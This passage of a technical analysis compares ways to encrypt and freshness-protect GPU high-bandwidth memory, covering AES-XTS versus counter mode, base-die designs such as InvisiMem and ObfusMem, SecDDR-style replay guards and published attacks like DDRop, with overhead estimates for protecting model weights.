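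Counter mode hides the repetition, but each write to a line needs a new counter value. In the design that Yuan and colleagues simulated, each 128-byte line has its own 7-bit counter, and 128 lines share a larger one. When a line's counter has used all 128 of its values, the GPU has to raise the shared counter and re-encrypt all 16 KB. A training program that rewrites all the weights together could use the training step number instead, but that would not cover data it writes less regularly.

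Some data in HBM changes even during inference. A language model's key-value cache holds intermediate results for the text of each conversation, and the GPU reuses that space as conversations start and end. An attacker who could both tap the link and send prompts to the service might record the ciphertext that known prompts produce at particular addresses, then look for matches when other people use the service. This would be much harder to arrange than WireTap, but it remains possible under AES-XTS, which therefore protects a company's weights better than its users' conversations.

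### What remains exposed

The DRAM needs readable addresses to find the data, so these still cross the link unencrypted. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that a probe on the bus also shows whether each request is a read or a write. The order and size of the reads would reveal much of a model's structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, they could also show which parts it used. The timing of the traffic shows when the service is busy and roughly how long a response takes.

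AMD's newer processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the cloud provider's software from reading even the encrypted memory of a protected virtual machine. This prevents that software from collecting ciphertext for a dictionary attack. The ciphertext would still be exposed to the base die and to a probe on the link.

An attacker could also replay old ciphertext, because AES-XTS doesn't check whether data is current. Intel lists no protection against physical replay even for its stronger mode, which adds a 29-bit tag to each 64-byte line. The tag is kept in the space for error-correcting codes, which adds no memory traffic but leaves fewer bits for correcting errors. A random forgery would pass about once in 537 million (2²⁹) tries.

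Weights that the GPU loads only once under a new key have no earlier version to replay. An attacker could at most restore whatever those addresses had held since the GPU made the key. Data that changes needs protection against replay, and some designs give the memory side a small role in providing it.

Finally, the **GPU die** still holds the plaintext, and now it also holds the key. Lee and colleagues review attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, disturb its power supply or clock, or probe its internal wires. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, explain that variations in power use can reveal a cryptographic key. An attacker who got the memory key this way could decrypt everything they had recorded from the link since the GPU generated that key.

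It is hard to judge how easy this would be on a large GPU. Wang and Oswald expect GPUs to give off more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data. But Lee and colleagues note that a GPU does so many calculations at once that individual values are hard to pick out. This parallelism might also help to hide the work of many AES engines, though an attacker with weeks to work could average out some of the noise.

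Flaws in the processor maker's firmware may be a more realistic danger. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained several such flaws to extract the secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, and could then forge attestation reports. When the customer trusts only one party, nothing else protects the customer if that party makes a mistake.

### Precedents in shipped hardware

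Encrypting from the processor's memory controller is well proven with ordinary server memory. The best candidate for a precedent with HBM is Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU with 64 GB of HBM2e in its package and up to 1 TB/s of bandwidth. Intel's technical overview (2022) lists memory encryption with 128 keys among the chip's features.

The same overview rules out SGX and multi-key encryption when the HBM is the only memory or acts as a cache for DDR. It doesn't specify whether they work in the third mode, where HBM and DDR appear to software as separate pools, or whether the simpler single-key encryption ever covers HBM. Intel's specification also warns that its chips do not support encryption for every type of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Infuses CPUs With HBM2E, Sapphire Rapids Incoming* reports that the HBM2E controller has the same architecture as the DDR5 one. That makes a shared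 encryption engine plausible, but counting Xeon Max as a chip that encrypts HBM would require better evidence.

Sources also disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of what protected execution costs, states that the Blackwell-generation B100 added HBM encryption, which the older H100 lacked. The study could not test this because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the HBM of both generations as plaintext behind access controls. Wang and Oswald credit even Hopper, the H100's generation, with "memory encryption", so writers don't all mean the same thing by the term.

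Jain and colleagues are more convincing here because they explicitly distinguish controlling who may read the memory from encrypting the stored bits. A clear statement from Nvidia would settle whether the B100 encrypts its HBM. If it does, it is the missing precedent, and the objection about speed is much weaker.

### How much it would slow a GPU down

Jain and colleagues claim "prohibitive overhead" without separating the overhead of encryption from that of counters and tags. Yuan and colleagues separated them by simulating a GPU modelled on Nvidia's Volta generation, with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth and AES engines in every memory controller. They ran fourteen programs, from graph search to fluid simulation, with several forms of protection.

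Counter mode with tags and an integrity tree cut the number of instructions completed per cycle by 65.9% on average, and by 91% in the worst case. The slowdown came from fetching the counters, tags and tree over the same wires as the program's own data, not from the AES calculations. Yuan and colleagues found that performance hardly improved when they set the time for all cryptography to zero, but that the GPU ran almost as fast as an unprotected one when they instead gave it perfect caches for the counters, tags and tree.

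The 65.9% also comes from a basic version of the design, without the hardware that merges repeated requests for the same counters or tags. It illustrates the risk of copying a CPU design onto a GPU, but it is a poor estimate of the overhead of a careful design.

The space requirements are more moderate than the 25% that SGX once reserved. For every 4 GB of protected memory, the simulated designs needed:

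| Extra data | Counter mode | Direct encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Counters | 32 MB | none |
| Tags | 256 MB | 256 MB |
| Integrity tree | 2 MB | 17 MB |
| Total | 290 MB (7.1%) | 273 MB (6.7%) |

A 7.1% overhead would take up about 31 GB of the MI455X's 432 GB, instead of 108 GB. Direct encryption without tags or a tree needs no extra space.

Yuan and colleagues found that this last option costs little speed, because a GPU has thousands of threads and can work on some while others wait for data. It outperformed counter mode even when each encryption took 160 cycles. The waiting does require more reads to be in progress at once. If decryption added 20 nanoseconds, an HBM4 stack running at full speed would need

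2,048 GB/s × 20 ns ≈ 41 KB

more data in flight, or 1,280 additional 32-byte reads. That is a modest amount for a chip with megabytes of cache. Intel likewise expects TME's effect on performance to be "relatively small", though it says this about CPUs and gives no measurements.

The simulation is limited evidence for current hardware. Nvidia's Rubin has about 25 times the memory bandwidth of the simulated GPU and would need proportionally more encryption capacity. That capacity takes up chip area and power, which instructions per cycle do not measure. The simulated programs also predate large language models. Measurements of today's confidential GPUs cannot supply the missing evidence, since *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes their main overheads to PCIe transfers and launching programs on the GPU.

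A GPU running a language model reads the weights in long, predictable runs, which should keep the extra traffic from tags close to its minimum. In the simulated design, each 128-byte line has 8 bytes of tags, so reading the tags adds 6.25% to memory traffic. A model whose speed depends entirely on memory bandwidth would produce about 6% less text per second. Storing the tags with the error-correcting codes, as Intel does, could avoid most of that loss if HBM4 has enough spare bits.

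## The case for putting encryption in the base die

A GPU that encrypts in its memory controller still has to send addresses that the DRAM can read. A base die with decryption circuits could accept encrypted addresses, so someone tapping the interposer link would no longer learn which parts of a model the GPU reads. The fullest argument for this comes from two 2017 designs, InvisiMem and ObfusMem. It doesn't cover all three designs that "encryption in the base die" could mean, which protect different parts of the package.

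### One block of weights in three designs

Suppose the GPU writes 32 two-byte weights, or 64 bytes. An HBM4 stack transfers the 64 bytes in two 32-byte accesses, and AES processes them as four 16-byte blocks.

With **storage encryption** alone, the 32 weights cross the interposer link as plaintext. An engine in the base die encrypts them with a key that never leaves that die, and the ciphertext goes up the TSVs into the DRAM cells. On a read, the engine decrypts the block and sends the weights back across the link as plaintext. The GPU needs no key or new circuits.

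Storage encryption therefore protects the parts that are hardest to probe and leaves the easiest one unprotected. It would protect data from a hidden circuit in a DRAM die, or from someone who could send commands to the DRAM from behind the engine. It would not stop ordinary read commands from the GPU's side, because the engine decrypts for anyone who sends them. It is most useful for data that remains after the power is off. *Thoughts on Security for CXL 3.x GFAM Clusters with Embedded Compute* (Warner, 2023), a talk on memory attached over the CXL standard, lists data left on discarded modules as a reason to encrypt, but mainly for memory that, unlike HBM, keeps its contents when switched off.

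Encrypting in the base die also complicates error correction. The GPU's memory controller would check the error-correcting code only after the base die had decrypted the data. Under AES-XTS that is too late, because decryption spreads one wrong bit over the whole block. The stack would have to correct errors before decrypting or use counter mode, in which a wrong bit in the encrypted data affects only the same bit in the decrypted data.

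**Link encryption** alone needs an engine on each die and a session key that both dies hold. The GPU encrypts the 32 weights and sends the ciphertext across the link, and the base die decrypts it and stores plaintext. On a read, the base die encrypts the weights again before sending them back. Link ciphertext lasts for only one crossing, so the two engines can use counter mode with a shared count that increases with every transfer, without storing a counter for each block. The same weights then produce different ciphertext on every read, which AES-XTS in the GPU's controller cannot achieve. A probe on the link captures only ciphertext, but the TSVs still carry plaintext and the DRAM cells still store it.

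With **both**, the base die removes the link encryption from arriving data and applies storage encryption before sending it up the TSVs. The weights are then unreadable on the link, in the TSVs and in the cells. They are still plaintext between the two engines, and the base die holds both keys. If both layers use counter mode, a designer can keep the plaintext off the wires even there:

stored block = received block ⊕ (link pad ⊕ storage pad)

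The base die combines the two pads first, so the data goes straight from one ciphertext to the other. That would frustrate someone probing the base die, but a malicious circuit inside it could still apply the link pad by itself and recover the weights.

Glew, Gerrity and Tegreene's *Encrypted memory* (2015), a patent filed in 2011, distinguishes channel encryption, which logic inside the memory can undo, from storage encryption. In one version, the processor does the storage encryption and the memory only adds and removes the channel encryption. A memory stack built this way could protect its link to the processor without needing access to the plaintext.

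### What each design leaves readable

The table shows what form an attacker would find the weights in at each point. "None" describes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which, according to Jain and colleagues, use access controls to protect plaintext.

| Exposure point | None | GPU-side | Storage only | Link only | Link plus storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU die | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext |
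| Interposer link, data | plaintext | ciphertext | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext |
| Interposer link, addresses | readable | readable | readable | can be hidden | can be hidden |
| Base die | plaintext | ciphertext | plaintext and key | plaintext and key | plaintext and keys |
| Test port on the link side of the base die's engines | plaintext | ciphertext | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext |
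| Test port on the DRAM side of the engines | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext | plaintext | ciphertext |
| TSVs | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext | plaintext | ciphertext |
| DRAM cells | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext | plaintext | ciphertext |

For data alone, GPU-side encryption is at least as good as every base-die design in every row, and it keeps the key off the base die. The base die does better only in the address row.

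The two test ports listed in the table pose different risks. The direct-access port bypasses the host, so it would naturally sit on the DRAM side of the engines. With link encryption alone, an intruder using that port would get plaintext. In the combined design, the port would also expose plaintext if it were placed between the two engines. If a designer left the key registers within reach of the IEEE 1500 port, an intruder could take the keys and decrypt whatever they had recorded elsewhere.

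Warner found a similar trade-off in CXL. Encrypting the links and the stored data separately leaves plaintext in the chips between them, so the customer has to trust the maker of the network switches and whoever manages the network. If the host encrypts the data, the customer needs to trust neither. But a memory module that can decrypt the data can also compress it or compute on it, and each module can have its own key.

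### Why someone would want to hide addresses

Memory addresses alone can reveal secrets. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes Membuster, an attack on programs inside Intel's SGX, which encrypted their data in memory. The attackers recorded the addresses sent over the memory bus and used their control of the operating system to cause more cache misses, so that more of the program's memory accesses reached the bus. They recovered application secrets from these recordings without decrypting any data.

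Language models have a weakness of this kind because they start by looking up each token, a word or piece of a word, in a table that turns it into a list of numbers. *Palermo* (2024) gives this as a reason to hide memory accesses, because someone who watches the memory bus could try the layouts of common models and match addresses to tokens. If each row of the table takes up 16,384 bytes, for example, a read that starts 81,920,000 bytes into the table fetches row 5,000, and the row number identifies the token. The model feeds its own output back in as it writes, so the addresses would reveal replies as well as prompts. A busy server mixes tokens from many users, which would make the record harder to separate by user, but the addresses would still reveal the words.

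A GPU could close this leak by itself if it read the entire table at each step to hide which rows the model needs. A table of 128,000 such rows takes up about 2.1 GB, and Nvidia's Rubin, at 22 TB/s, could read it in only about 95 microseconds. Encrypted addresses would help with mixture-of-experts models, for which reading everything would be much too slow because their speed depends on leaving most of their weights unread at each step.

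They help only against someone on the link. *BOLT* points to two leaks that arise elsewhere: programs that share a processor can learn about each other's memory use through its caches, and a GPU's dependence on its host can reveal what an otherwise isolated HBM is doing. Addresses also matter less to a company that only wants to protect its weights, because they expose a model's structure, which isn't enough to run the model.

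### Oblivious RAM and the alternative

Oblivious RAM (ORAM), the established way to hide addresses, assumes that the memory is untrustworthy. An observer can see every address but can't tell from them which data the program is using. In Path ORAM, a common version, the processor arranges memory as a tree and assigns each block to a random path through it. To fetch a block, the processor reads the whole path, assigns the block to a new random path, and writes re-encrypted data back along the old one.

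*D-ORAM* gives the example of a 4 GB tree with 24 levels and four blocks at each node. Even if the processor caches the top three levels, it has to read 84 blocks and write 84 back for each block the program requests. At that ratio, a 2,048 GB/s HBM4 stack would deliver about 12 GB/s of useful data.

Aga and Narayanasamy (2017), in *InvisiMem*, saw that this effort is necessary only because ordinary DRAM cannot decrypt. They used a memory stack whose bottom logic layer could compute and exchange packets with the processor. If the customer trusts that layer, the processor can encrypt the address and the layer can decrypt it inside the stack. The observer sees only random-looking bits, and the DRAM gets one request instead of 168.

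### InvisiMem

A patent on the design, *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, sets out each step. The processor first gives the logic layer a set of keys over a protected exchange, and the two chips set matching counters. To write a 64-byte block:

1. The processor encrypts the address and the command together, using a pad it makes from an address key and the address counter.
2. It splits the data into four 16-byte chunks and encrypts each one with its own pad, made from a data key, the data counter, a fixed value and the number of the chunk.
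3. It adds one 16-byte tag for the address and another for the data, and sends a 112-byte packet.
4. The logic layer checks both tags and decrypts the address. It stores the data as it arrived, still encrypted, together with the data tag and the counter value.
5. It sends back a dummy response.

A read request has the same size and layout as a write request, with encrypted random data in place of the weights, so an observer can't tell them apart. The logic layer decrypts the address, fetches the block and checks its tag. It then encrypts the stored ciphertext again under a separate link key and returns it in a 120-byte packet. The processor decrypts the outer layer of encryption, reads the counter value that the memory stored with the block, and uses it to decrypt the inner layer.

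Without the second layer of encryption, the stored ciphertext would cross the link unchanged on every read. An observer could recognise a block each time it was read and reconstruct much of the access pattern without seeing an address. The second layer would matter a lot for model weights, which stay the same through thousands of reads.

In the table's terms, InvisiMem combines link encryption with encryption by the processor. The logic layer never has to decrypt the data, but it holds the data key because it needs the key to check the data tag. The processor finishes the tag with a pad made with that key, and the logic layer must recompute the pad to check the tag. A malicious logic layer could use the same key to read all the data.

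Even when packets are encrypted and equal in size, an observer can see when memory is busy, and can use the delay before a response to infer whether two reads fell in the same DRAM row. A stricter version of InvisiMem hides this timing information by making both chips send packets at a constant rate. When either chip has nothing to send, it sends a dummy packet of random data, which the other discards.

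The patent reports simulations of 22 standard CPU programs. InvisiMem slowed them by an average of 10.81% compared with ordinary unprotected DRAM, or 14.21% with constant-rate packets. These averages understate the slowdown from protection because the same smart memory without protection was 4.02% faster than ordinary DRAM. Compared with that unprotected smart memory, the slowdowns were roughly 15% and 19%. One program, a fluid simulation called bwaves, ran 52.65% slower than on ordinary DRAM even without constant-rate packets.

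InvisiMem also uses a lot of memory. Each 64-byte block has an 8-byte counter and a 16-byte tag. In the more compact of two layouts, the logic layer stores the counters and tags for two blocks of data in one extra 64-byte block. The patent's figure of 91.66% for space utilization counts the counters and tags as useful contents. Only two-thirds of the space holds the program's own data, so a 64 GB stack would have room for about 43 GB of weights. The shared counters and tags do, however, remove the need for an integrity tree.

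### ObfusMem

In *ObfusMem*, Awad, Wang and colleagues (2017) independently proposed much the same idea. They placed one controller in the processor and another in the memory's logic layer, and the two establish shared session keys that last until the next reboot. The processor applies counter-mode encryption twice, once to protect the stored data and again to protect everything on the bus. Repeated requests to the same address look different each time, which hides where the program reads, how often it returns there and how much memory it uses.

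ObfusMem hides whether a request is a read or a write by pairing each real read with a dummy write and each real write with a dummy read. The dummy requests always go to one fixed memory address, but counter-mode encryption makes that address look different each time. An observer sees one read and one write every time and cannot tell which is real.

Memory with several channels also leaks part of the address through the choice of channel, even if all the bits are encrypted. To hide that choice, ObfusMem sends fake requests on any idle channels when the processor sends a real one.

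ObfusMem added 10.9% to programs' running time on average and 32.1% in the worst case, and took up at most 2% of memory. In the same comparison, ORAM added 946.1%, making programs take more than ten times as long. The InvisiMem patent reports a smaller ORAM slowdown of about four times on the best hardware of the time. Either slowdown would rule out ORAM for a GPU that is short of bandwidth.

The two 2017 designs have similar slowdowns but protect different things. InvisiMem's 10.81% slowdown includes checks that stored data is unaltered and current. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues note that ObfusMem leaves data integrity to a separate tree, which they see as limiting how well it scales. ObfusMem also still leaks information through timing and heat.

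Dummy requests also slow other programs. Wang and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor running one protected program beside seven ordinary ones. The protected program lost only about 10% of its performance, but its dummy traffic on the other channels slowed the ordinary programs significantly. A cloud GPU that several customers share would have the same problem.

### The Hybrid Memory Cube and HBM4

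The smart memory in the InvisiMem patent is a modified Hybrid Memory Cube (HMC), an earlier kind of stacked DRAM. HMC and HBM4 both stack DRAM dies on a logic die and connect them with TSVs. *ShieldCXL* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes HMC as expensive, limited to about 2 GB and now discontinued. Those objections don't apply to HBM4, since AI accelerators already depend on it and a stack holds up to 64 GB. But HBM4 differs from HMC in ways that make the 2017 results a poor guide to the overhead of address hiding.

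HMC was a separate component, connected to the processor by wires across the circuit board. Address encryption protected those wires, which an attacker could reach with fairly ordinary equipment. HBM4's link is inside the GPU package, where only the best-equipped attackers could tap it, so the same protection matters less to most customers.

The interfaces differ even more. An HMC's logic layer contains the memory controller, so the processor sends it a packet with an address and waits for a response. An HBM4 stack receives separate row and column commands from the controller on the GPU die and must return the data after a fixed delay. To hide addresses, the GPU would have to encrypt these commands, and the base die would have to decrypt them without disrupting their timing. Shared counters make this feasible because both chips can prepare their pads in advance and then need only an XOR.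 No source discussed here describes such a scheme for HBM4.

Dummy requests would be the most expensive part to carry over. HMC has separate wires for each direction, so a dummy write can travel towards the memory while real data comes back. HBM4 uses the same data lines for both. If every 32-byte read came with a 32-byte dummy write, the useful bandwidth of a stack would fall from 2,048 GB/s to 1,024 GB/s at best:

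2,048 GB/s × 32 ÷ (32 + 32) = 1,024 GB/s

A model whose speed depends on memory bandwidth would then generate text about half as fast, a far bigger loss than ObfusMem's 10.9%. The designers of an inference GPU could reasonably leave this part out. Nearly all the traffic is reads, so hiding that a request is a read protects very little. Without it, writes to the key-value cache would stay visible and would show when the model was processing text.

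The other kinds of dummy traffic suit a language model better. Rubin's eight stacks have 256 channels, so in the worst case one request could trigger 255 fake ones. But a model that streams its weights from all the stacks keeps most channels busy anyway, so it needs fewer dummies. *ShieldCXL*, a more recent design for memory attached over CXL, sends dummies only when the link is idle. Choi and colleagues found that it ran at 97.6% of the speed of a version without dummies, and that all its protections together slowed programs by 4.7%. CXL helps by sending everything in units of one fixed size, each of which can carry several requests or pieces of data, whereas HBM4's interface has no such units.

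Dummy traffic would also add more to power use on HBM4 than on HMC. HMC's links send empty packets even when idle, so replacing those with dummies adds little to the power they draw, whereas an idle HBM4 link draws less power to begin with. Even with HMC's links, InvisiMem's constant-rate version used 53.03% more energy than ordinary DRAM, compared with 24.98% more for the unprotected smart memory.

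Encryption itself takes power as well. The InvisiMem simulations assumed 302 picojoules for each 16-byte AES block. At the full speed of an HBM4 stack, that would be

2,048 GB/s ÷ 16 bytes × 302 pJ ≈ 39 watts

for one pass, and link plus storage encryption takes two passes in the base die. Circuits made in a current process should use much less than that 2017 assumption. But the heat would arise underneath as many as sixteen DRAM dies, which lose their charge faster when they are warm. An engine on the GPU die would be closer to the cooling.

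### Whether to trust the stack as one unit

The argument for trusting a stack starts with how hard its wiring is to probe. Wang and colleagues explain that adding a security chip to an ordinary memory module would not be enough, because the chip would have to send decrypted addresses to the DRAM over wires on the module's circuit board, where an attacker could read them. In a stack, the addresses travel over TSVs, which the InvisiMem patent describes as almost impossible to probe without destroying the package. HBM4's construction gives no reason to think probing is easier there.

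Hidden wires make a stack hard to tap, but its chips may still be malicious or faulty. Of the two 2017 designs, ObfusMem adds the memory to what the customer must trust, while InvisiMem adds only the logic layer. InvisiMem's choice is easier to defend. Choi and colleagues also leave the DRAM dies untrusted, partly because of RowHammer, and they warn that memory inside a processor's package remains vulnerable to it. RowHammer flips bits, and a variant called RAMBleed can also read them. Link encryption alone leaves plaintext in the cells, and sealing the package doesn't protect it from either attack.

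Trusting the logic layer was also simpler in 2017, when designers could treat it as a single component with a known job. An HBM4 base die also holds the test circuits, and a custom one adds logic that several companies may have helped to design and make. A GPU with twelve stacks has twelve of these dies, each holding keys. If every stack has its own data key, one compromised base die exposes only the twelfth of the weights in its stack. If all the stacks share a data key, as they might in a simple copy of InvisiMem, that die could also give an attacker the key to the data in the other eleven.

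Hiding addresses does not require the base die to have a data key. *ShieldCXL* has the CPU encrypt the data, while the controller on the memory side makes and checks the tags. A GPU could similarly encrypt its weights with a key it never shares, then add link encryption that covers both the ciphertext and the addresses. The base die would remove the link encryption, read the address and store the weights still encrypted. A malicious base die could still record which addresses the GPU used, but it could not read the weights. This design would need a second encryption engine on the GPU die, and it would rule out any computing or compression inside the stack that needs plaintext.

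## Encrypting in the GPU while the base die guards against replay

Even if only the GPU holds the data key, it can still accept old data as current, because neither encryption nor an authentication tag proves freshness. The GPU could check freshness alone with an integrity tree, but that would use a lot of bandwidth. A small circuit at the memory end of the link can guard against replay with less bandwidth, and it doesn't need the key that decrypts the data. SecDDR (Fakhrzadehgan et al., 2023) proposes this arrangement for server memory.

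### DDRop and stale data in servers

Attackers can already exploit the lack of freshness in servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) attacked DDR5 servers with a plug-in board like those in the 2025 attacks. The board's parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software, as a dishonest cloud provider would.

The board corrupts a write command so that it fails the module's parity check, a test for transmission errors. The module discards the command, but the board blocks its error report. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, while the old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. DDRop does this with the memory running at full speed. Earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down to do so, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack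 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

On Intel's TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can use. Trusted firmware fills a new page table with empty entries. The researchers planted data in that part of memory beforehand and dropped the firmware's writes, so the planted data became the page table. Their virtual machine could then reach any physical address.

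In one demonstration, the attackers overwrote the encrypted settings of a victim's virtual machine. They didn't have the victim's key, so the new settings decrypted to random bits. One of those bits turns on debugging, so each attempt had a 50% chance of enabling it. When an attempt succeeded, they copied the victim's memory as plaintext through the normal debugging interface and then restored the original settings.

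This worked only in TDX's default mode. TDX's stronger mode adds tags that prevent tampering with data under someone else's key, but attackers could still alter their own virtual machine's launch measurement, which records the software it started with. A virtual machine with a back door could then pass attestation as the one the customer expected. A month before the disclosure, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had listed replay among the kinds of tampering that TDX hardware detects.

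### Masking the tag with a shared counter

SecDDR leaves the encryption of the data as it is and changes how the tag crosses the memory bus. The processor and a circuit in the memory share a link key, which they agree on at start-up, and a counter that both increase at every read or write. To write a block, the processor encrypts the data and computes:

tag = MAC(tag key, address, data)

pad = AES(link key, counter)

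masked tag = tag ⊕ pad

On a write, the processor sends the encrypted data with the masked tag. The memory computes the same pad the processor used, removes it and stores the plain tag beside the data. On a read, the memory masks the stored tag with a new pad, and the processor removes that pad and checks the tag. Because the memory only adds and removes pads and never checks the data, it needs neither the data key nor the tag key.

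Suppose an attacker records the memory's response when the counter stands at 500 and replays it when the counter stands at 900, after the data has changed. The processor unmasks the tag with pad 900, but the memory masked it with pad 500, so the result doesn't match the data and the processor raises an error. If the attacker replays an old write instead, the memory unmasks the tag with the wrong pad and stores a meaningless result, which the processor detects when it next reads the block.

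The processor counts a **dropped write** but the memory doesn't, so their counters no longer match and all later reads fail. This should also catch DDRop, as long as the memory doesn't count commands it discards. Accidental transmission errors would cause the same mismatch, so a product would need a safe way to resynchronize the counters.

**Misdirected writes** are harder to catch. An attacker can change the row address in an activate command so that data meant for row X lands in row Y. Both chips count the write, so their counters still match, and row X keeps its old data and a valid tag. SecDDR adds to each write a 16-bit checksum of the data and full address. The processor encrypts the checksum with a pad that also depends on the address, and the memory verifies it before storing the data.

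An attacker could also turn a write into a read and intercept the reply, and the counters would still match. SecDDR therefore uses even counter values for reads and odd ones for writes, so that a changed command produces the wrong pad.

A random guess at the checksum succeeds once in 65,536 tries. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 1,385 years for a 50% chance of success, but this assumes one try every 11 days, the rate at which natural errors might occur on a poor memory channel. An attacker who tried more often would stand out. But an attacker who runs the data centre could ignore the alarms, so the chip itself would have to stop working after a few failures.

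No guard on the memory side can detect stale data that arises inside the processor. *CacheWarp* describes an attack on AMD processors in which software discards changed data from the cache before it reaches memory. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), software reroutes the AMD security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. In both cases the memory never receives the write, so the two counters would still match.

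### What the simulation measured

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues simulated a four-core processor with 16 GB of DDR4 memory on one channel, running the SPEC 2017 processor benchmarks and a set of graph-analysis programs. With AES-XTS, SecDDR ran within 1% of the speed of a system that only encrypted its memory. Most of the slowdown came from the checksum, which lengthens each write from eight transfers to ten.

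The headline comparisons need some care. The main comparison uses a 64-ary integrity tree, in which each node covers 64 items in the level below.

| SecDDR compared with | Encryption | Average gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 64-ary integrity tree | AES-XTS for SecDDR, counter mode for the tree | 18.8% |
| 64-ary integrity tree | counter mode for both | 9.6% |
| InvisiMem-style channel on a slower bus | AES-XTS for both | 7.8% |
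| InvisiMem-style channel at full bus speed | AES-XTS for both | about 3% |

About half of the 18.8% comes from the switch to AES-XTS, which has no counters to fetch. Without counters, AES-XTS can't use a tree built on them. The alternative is a tree of hashes computed from the tags, which slowed programs by 38.8%. A designer who has already chosen AES-XTS and wants freshness would gain much more than 18.8% from SecDDR.

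SecDDR's 7.8% advantage over an InvisiMem-style channel is a poor guide to HBM4. InvisiMem checks tags in the memory, so a plug-in module would need a central chip to gather each block. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues assumed that this chip would slow the bus from 3,200 to 2,400 million transfers per second. An HBM4 stack already sends all its data through one base die, so the 3% figure is a better guide. On a few programs that write a lot, SecDDR was slower than the InvisiMem-style channel, by 6.6% in the worst case.

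These results are also for a CPU, and the simulated channel carries 25.6 GB/s, one eightieth of an HBM4 stack's bandwidth. SecDDR gained most on graph programs that jump around in memory, where a tree needs many extra reads. A tree should do better on a language model's weights, which are read in long runs.

GPUs do have other reasons to avoid trees. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou point out that a GPU divides its memory into partitions, which makes it hard to store counters and trees and keep them consistent. *Plutus* puts the extra traffic from tags and counters at more than 200% for irregular access patterns. SecDDR needs no tree, and each of its channels works independently, but it still must store and fetch tags. The simulated system kept them in the chips for error-correcting codes, where they used no extra bandwidth. The "within 1%" result depends on having that space.

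### The same division of work in HBM4

None of the designs discussed here puts SecDDR into HBM4, so what follows is inference. The GPU would hold the data key and the tag key, encrypt the weights, and compute and check the tags. The base die would hold the link key and the counters, add and remove pads, and check write addresses.

This would take little hardware. Each of the stack's 64 pseudo-channels would need its own counter, and at 8 bytes each, as in SecDDR, the counters would total 512 bytes. If each tag covers a 128-byte line, a pseudo-channel running at its full 32 GB/s needs 250 million pads a second. The AES engine that Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues assumed can make about 414 million a second and occupies 0.15 mm² in an old 45-nanometre process. Sixty-four of them would occupy 9.6 mm² in that process and far less in a modern base die.

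The power would also be modest. With the 302 picojoules per AES block that the InvisiMem simulations assumed, one pad per line would use

2,048 GB/s ÷ 128 bytes × 302 pJ ≈ 4.8 watts

instead of the 39 watts needed to encrypt everything that crosses the link. Masking only the tags does leave the ciphertext recognisable each time the GPU reads it, and the addresses stay visible too.

Finding room for the tags is harder, because it is unclear whether HBM4's error-correction bits can hold them. If not, the GPU could store the tags in ordinary memory and send the base die their addresses. Using one tag for a larger block would reduce the overhead. An 8-byte tag for every 512 bytes takes up 1.6% of the memory, or 1 GB of a 64 GB stack. But for small, scattered reads, the GPU would have to fetch all 512 bytes to check any part of a block.

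The address checksum raises a similar problem. HBM4 sends each line in eight transfers, with no extra transfer to hold a checksum. A company that specifies both the GPU and a custom base die could change the interface to make room. Or each chip could use the link key to compute a running total of the commands, and the two chips could compare totals at intervals. This would add no bits to each write, but an attacker could use stale data until the next comparison.

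Moving the guard from a memory module to a base die also changes whom the customer has to trust. SecDDR puts its circuit on the same chip that stores the tags, so the customer doesn't have to trust the other memory chips. If one of them returns old data, the data won't match the current tag. In HBM4, the circuit would be in the base die and the tags in the DRAM dies above it. A malicious DRAM die could return an old block with its old tag, and the base die would mask that tag with a valid new pad. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe a version for ordinary modules that has the same weakness. Its circuit sits in a buffer chip, so the customer has to trust the whole module.

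A compromised base die could replay old blocks, drop or misdirect writes, and record the addresses that the GPU uses. Without the GPU's keys, it could not read the weights or forge valid tags for new data. If the direct-access test port allows writes, an attacker could also use it to restore an old block and its tag, bypassing the base die's replay protection. The design would therefore depend on the whole stack and its test ports for freshness, but only on the GPU for secrecy.

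The guard would therefore help against an attacker who can alter signals on the interposer link but doesn't control the stack. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues exclude attacks inside a chip package from their threat model, and HBM4's entire link is inside one. But dropping writes may take far fewer contacts than copying weights. DDRop interferes with a few command and error wires, while copying weights requires reading thousands of data lines. If HBM4 also discards corrupted commands, an attacker might need to reach only a handful of wires on one channel.

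### Whether stealing weights requires stale data

If the GPU encrypts, a thief who taps the link records ciphertext, with or without a freshness check. The check matters to secrecy only if tampering can make the GPU expose plaintext.

On some accelerators, tampering with memory can't expose secrets. In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) designed a neural-network accelerator that has no instruction for outputting secrets in plaintext and encrypts every result with a key it shares with the user. An attacker who changes the data in memory, or even the order of the instructions, will get wrong answers that are still encrypted. The user can therefore choose secrecy without using tags or freshness checks, and a prototype of that version was at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. Hua and colleagues contrast this with CPUs, where trusted software is allowed to output secrets,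 so an attacker who corrupts that software may be able to get them.

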